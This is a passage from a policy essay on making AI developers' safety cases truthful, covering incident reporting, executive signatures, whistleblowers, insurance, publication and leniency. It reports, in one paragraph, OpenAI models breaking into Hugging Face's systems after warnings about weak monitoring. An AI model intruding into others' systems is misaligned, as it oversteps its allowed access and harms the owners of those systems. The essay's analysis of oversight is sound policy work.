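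An authority could require developers to report within a week any result that would have changed an answer in the safety case. American carmakers must similarly tell the safety regulator about a safety defect within five working days of identifying it. That duty failed at General Motors, which fitted an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, stalling the engine and disabling the airbags. Some of its engineers knew about the stalling for about a decade, but the company classed it as an inconvenience to customers rather than a safety defect. A 2008 GM presentation advised staff to avoid words such as "defect" and "dangerous" in their reports. GM began a recall in 2014, and its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

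The regulator fined GM $35 million, then the legal maximum. That was about two hours' revenue for the company, which took in about $155 billion in 2013. GM later paid $900 million to settle a criminal case, but by then the deaths had made the defect impossible to ignore.

The duty to report should therefore depend on something observable, such as a score above a stated level, and not on whether the company calls it a defect.

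Incident reports are more useful if the safety case contains predictions to compare them with. Suppose the developer of M predicts in its safety case that the safeguards will let through about two serious hacking requests a month, and the logs for June contain seven. If the true average were two and the events were independent, seven or more would get through in only about 0.5% of months. But an authority checking twenty predictions every month should expect about one result this unlikely a year by chance, so such a result should start an inquiry, not trigger an automatic penalty. A company could avoid inquiries by predicting twenty failures a month, but its safety case would then be less likely to be accepted.

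The easiest way for a developer to report few incidents is to do little monitoring. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which twenty House Democrats wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives about weak monitoring months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to the letter, which cites The New York Times, the executives replied that tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time. OpenAI has since said that when it replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead.

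An authority can test a developer's monitoring by planting bad requests of its own. If it sends 50 to M and the developer logs only 15, the true number of incidents is probably more than three times the reported number.

### An executive's signature

Under the FRONTIER Act, outside auditors and verifiers must sign their reports, but no executive has to sign the developer's transparency report. The obvious model for requiring an executive's signature is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify that they have reviewed its accounts and know of no false statement or misleading omission. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can face ten years in prison, or twenty if they do so wilfully.

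The evidence is mixed on whether investors valued the signatures. In 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered executives at more than 900 large companies to swear that their companies' accounts were accurate. Beverly Hirtle found that the shares of 42 bank holding companies rose when their executives signed, especially where outsiders found the accounts hard to judge. Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues studied a wider range of companies and found no reaction in share prices.

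Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys reported in 2008 that after the law passed, companies manipulated their accounting entries less, as Congress had intended, but manipulated real activities more, for instance by cutting research spending to reach a profit target. The study could not separate the effect of the signature from the effects of the rest of the law or the scandals. Still, it suggests that an AI developer under a similar rule might stop misreporting test scores and make more use of choices that nobody has to certify, such as which tests to run.

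Prosecutors also struggled to prove what an executive knew. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification rules. Five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in a fraud of about $2.7 billion, but in 2005 a jury acquitted him on every charge. In 2009 a civil court, where the standard of proof is lower, ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion.

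Signing alone does not seem to make people honest. A well-known 2012 paper reported that people cheated less if they signed a form at the top. A larger study failed to reproduce the effect, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after researchers found fabricated data in one of its experiments.

A signature is therefore most useful if it requires the executive to do something that others can check. M's chief executive could certify that she had asked the head of each testing team, in writing, for any result that weakens the case, and attach the replies. She could not later deny knowing about any result in the replies, and a team leader who withheld one would have given a false answer in writing.

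### Employees who know

Staff can raise the chance of detection more cheaply than any inspector. Suppose eight people know that M's company left out a bad result, and each has a 3% chance of telling the authority. The chance that at least one of them does is about 22%. If better protection raised each person's chance to 10%, the chance of at least one report would rise to about 57%, and the penalty needed to cancel a gain of $250 million would fall from about $1.2 billion to about $440 million. Insiders can also often show what the company knew, which outsiders seldom can.

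On 13 October 2026, former employees described to British MPs the pressures on people in this position. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI, said he had felt pressure "to mince my words a bit in my public communications" and that some internal research and forecasts were stopped from being published (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). Steven Adler, who left in late 2024, said there had been resistance inside OpenAI to calling its technology "dangerous", much as there had been at GM. He acknowledged that the culture may have changed since he left. Their evidence concerns public statements, not safety cases, and both men had come to disagree with the company. But a developer that discourages a word in public will probably not welcome it in a safety case either.

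Speaking out can be expensive. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of shares at risk in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage.

By early October 2026 OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, which gave its staff a more recent reason for caution. One of the three, Jasmine Wang, had co-led the company's safety cases programme. OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It has said they broke its rules on sensitive information and were not fired for raising concerns. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to the company's safety bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny acting outside their jobs and say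 colleagues are now afraid to speak. Nolan concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026) that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. Companies have secrets worth protecting, and an engineer who leaks a way around M's safeguards could do real harm. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, staff who can't tell what they are allowed to disclose will probably disclose much less than they could.

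American law protects whistleblowers only in some cases. Sayidali and colleagues explain that federal law generally protects private-sector workers who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and that most state laws cover only reports of lawbreaking. California's SB 53 protects AI safety warnings, but only about risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Staff of listed companies may also be protected by Sarbanes-Oxley if their disclosures relate to fraud against shareholders, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*.

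Senator Chuck Grassley's US Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would protect warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger even if the employer had broken no law, according to LawAI. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley's office also blames severance and non-disclosure agreements for deterring staff from approaching the government. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee includes weak protection for whistleblowers among the ten gaps it identifies.

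An approval regime that forbids lying in a safety case would help whistleblowers, because an employee who reports a lie would be reporting a crime or a civil offence, which ordinary whistleblower laws are more likely to cover. But an employee who knows that a truthful case is badly slanted would still need a law like Grassley's bill for protection. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report incidents confidentially, but Rep. Trahan's office does not list whistleblower protection among the act's provisions.

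Rewards also seem to encourage employees to report fraud. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In health care, people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of the money recovered. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in that industry, compared with 14% in others. In 82% of cases with a named employee, that employee claimed to have lost their job, left under pressure or had their duties cut back.

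A tenth of a $100 million fine would be $10 million, enough to make up for what Kokotajlo risked. But if the fine grows by $1 million a day, the reward also grows the longer someone waits to report, so the authority should pay a larger share to people who come forward early.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

Accident victims can also make a false safety case expensive by suing, but approval may block some of their claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a high-risk medical device blocks many claims under state law. In *Buckman* (2001), it had ruled that patients could not bring state-law claims that someone had deceived the Food and Drug Administration to get a device onto the market.

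If the same applied to AI, acceptance would protect M's company from lawsuits as well as bring it sales, so the company would gain more from a false case. The law could prevent this by stating that acceptance is not a defence, or that a developer loses the defence if its case misled the authority.

The FRONTIER Act would protect verifiers from most lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe. Plaintiffs could sue them only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms might take on the work without this protection, but it would leave a lenient verifier with little to fear from the courts.

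The main argument of the essay in AI Frontiers that opposes letting developers choose their verifiers is that compulsory insurance would bring in a reader with money at stake. Suppose the law required M's company to insure against a disaster costing $10 billion. An insurer that put the yearly chance at 1% would have to charge at least $100 million a year, while one that put it at 0.1% could charge $10 million. The company could save that $90 million a year by making M safer, or by persuading the insurer that M was safer than it is. It would therefore still have an incentive to slant the case, but the insurer could lose $10 billion by believing it.

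Insurers, however, are limiting their coverage of AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Specialist policies cover at most $25–50 million per customer. OpenAI's cover is reportedly limited to about $300 million, less than a third of the $1 billion in damage that the FRONTIER Act treats as catastrophic.

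Insurers say they can't estimate how frequent or large AI losses will be, or see how their customers control the risk. Their AI exclusions mostly concern businesses that use AI, so they don't prove that nobody would insure a developer. But a law requiring $10 billion of cover today might amount to a ban, and requiring only $50 million would give the insurer little reason to investigate the developer.

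CSIS recommends a federal backstop for the largest losses, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power. Under that law, each American reactor carries private insurance, and if the damages from an accident exceed it, the operators of all the reactors contribute to the next layer. Each operator therefore has reason to care how carefully the others work. A similar pool for AI would make M's competitors liable for part of any disaster, which would give them a reason to look for gaps in its safety case, and they would be among the readers best able to spot them. They would also have reason to exaggerate the gaps to delay a rival, so the authority would have to check their objections.

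CSIS also wants governments to license independent verifiers, because insurers lack the information to judge developers on their own. Insurers may therefore need the verifiers that the AI Frontiers essay proposes to replace.

### Publishing the safety case

Outsiders can catch a false statement in a safety case only if they can see it. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case could challenge its claim about human oversight only because Google had published the case. Publication also lets hospital security teams compare the predictions in M's case with what they see on their own networks.

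*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's disclosure law, SB 53, as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check what they say. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could delay its transparency report for a confidential deployment. It could also redact the report, much as it could redact a verifier's report, but would have to send the government a complete copy. Verifiers' reports held by the government would be exempt from freedom of information requests, so the public would have to rely on the redacted versions.

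Some secrecy is necessary because a full case for M might show criminals which wordings nearly got past its filters and how its servers are protected, and show competitors how the company trained it. But neither group would gain much from knowing that engineers ran a test eleven times, that the highest score was 35 out of 40, or that four doubts remain unresolved. The authority could list such items and require every developer to publish them.

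For the rest, the developer could publish a digital fingerprint of the complete case on the day it files. Years later, once M is retired and the details are harmless, the developer could release the full case, and anyone could use the fingerprint to check that it matches the document the authority read.

Publication may also make developers less frank, because a company that expects a victim's lawyer to read its list of doubts will want to keep the list short. American law deals with a similar problem in aviation by keeping the official accident board's reports out of damages suits. An AI law could likewise prevent plaintiffs from using a disclosed doubt as an admission of fault, provided the company had acted on that doubt.

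### Where penalties fail

A fine can't undo a catastrophe, and the company may be unable to pay for the damage. If M's company has $20 billion and M causes $200 billion of harm, the company can pay for at most a tenth of it. So when it decides how much to spend on safety, it has reason to treat the disaster as a tenth as bad as it would be. The executives who signed the safety case may also have left years earlier and kept their bonuses.

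These objections apply mainly to penalties imposed only after harm occurs. An authority can punish a false statement as soon as a back-check or an employee reveals it, before M has hurt anyone and while the company can still pay. It can also require the company to hold back part of each signing executive's bonus until the safety case expires. Neither measure helps if a catastrophe is the first sign that the safety case is false, so penalties cannot replace scrutiny before release.

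Harsh penalties can also discourage a company from testing for flaws. Suppose a new test of M's safeguards would cost $1 million and has a 10% chance of revealing a serious flaw. If it does, the company must report the flaw and take M offline for two weeks to repair it, losing about $115 million in sales. On average, running the test costs the company $12.5 million. If the law punishes only knowing concealment, even a very large fine won't deter the company from skipping the test, because it would have no known flaw to conceal.

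Running the test can become cheaper for the company than skipping it if the authority withdraws acceptance when somebody else finds the flaw, whether or not the company knew about it. With a 20% chance of that happening and $2.2 billion of sales at stake, skipping the test costs about $44 million on average, which is more than running it costs. The authority can also make the most important tests compulsory after release.

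Whether the company reports a flaw it has found depends on how the authority treats developers that do. If reporting leads only to the two-week pause, the company loses $115 million, compared with an expected loss of about $436 million if it keeps quiet. If reporting leads to withdrawal, the company loses $2.2 billion for certain, so it can expect to lose less by keeping quiet. An authority that wants developers to report flaws must therefore be lenient with those that do so promptly.

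Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty. CSIS proposes an AI incident database on the same model.

Competition authorities go further and forgive even deliberate offences. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has promised immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel that confesses. Nathan Miller found that discoveries of cartels rose at first and then fell below their earlier level, as one would expect if the policy exposed existing cartels and deterred new ones. The policy works partly because each member fears that another will confess first. M's company has no co-conspirators, but an engineer on its staff who could claim a $10 million reward puts it under similar pressure to confess.

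Developers could also game leniency. A company might file a false case, sell M for ten months and then announce that it had just discovered the problem. The authority should offer leniency only for facts the developer did not know when it filed, and only if the developer reports them within days of learning them and before anyone else does. Dated test records would show when it learned them. A developer that knew from the start could still get a smaller fine by confessing, but it should have to hand over what it earned from the false case.
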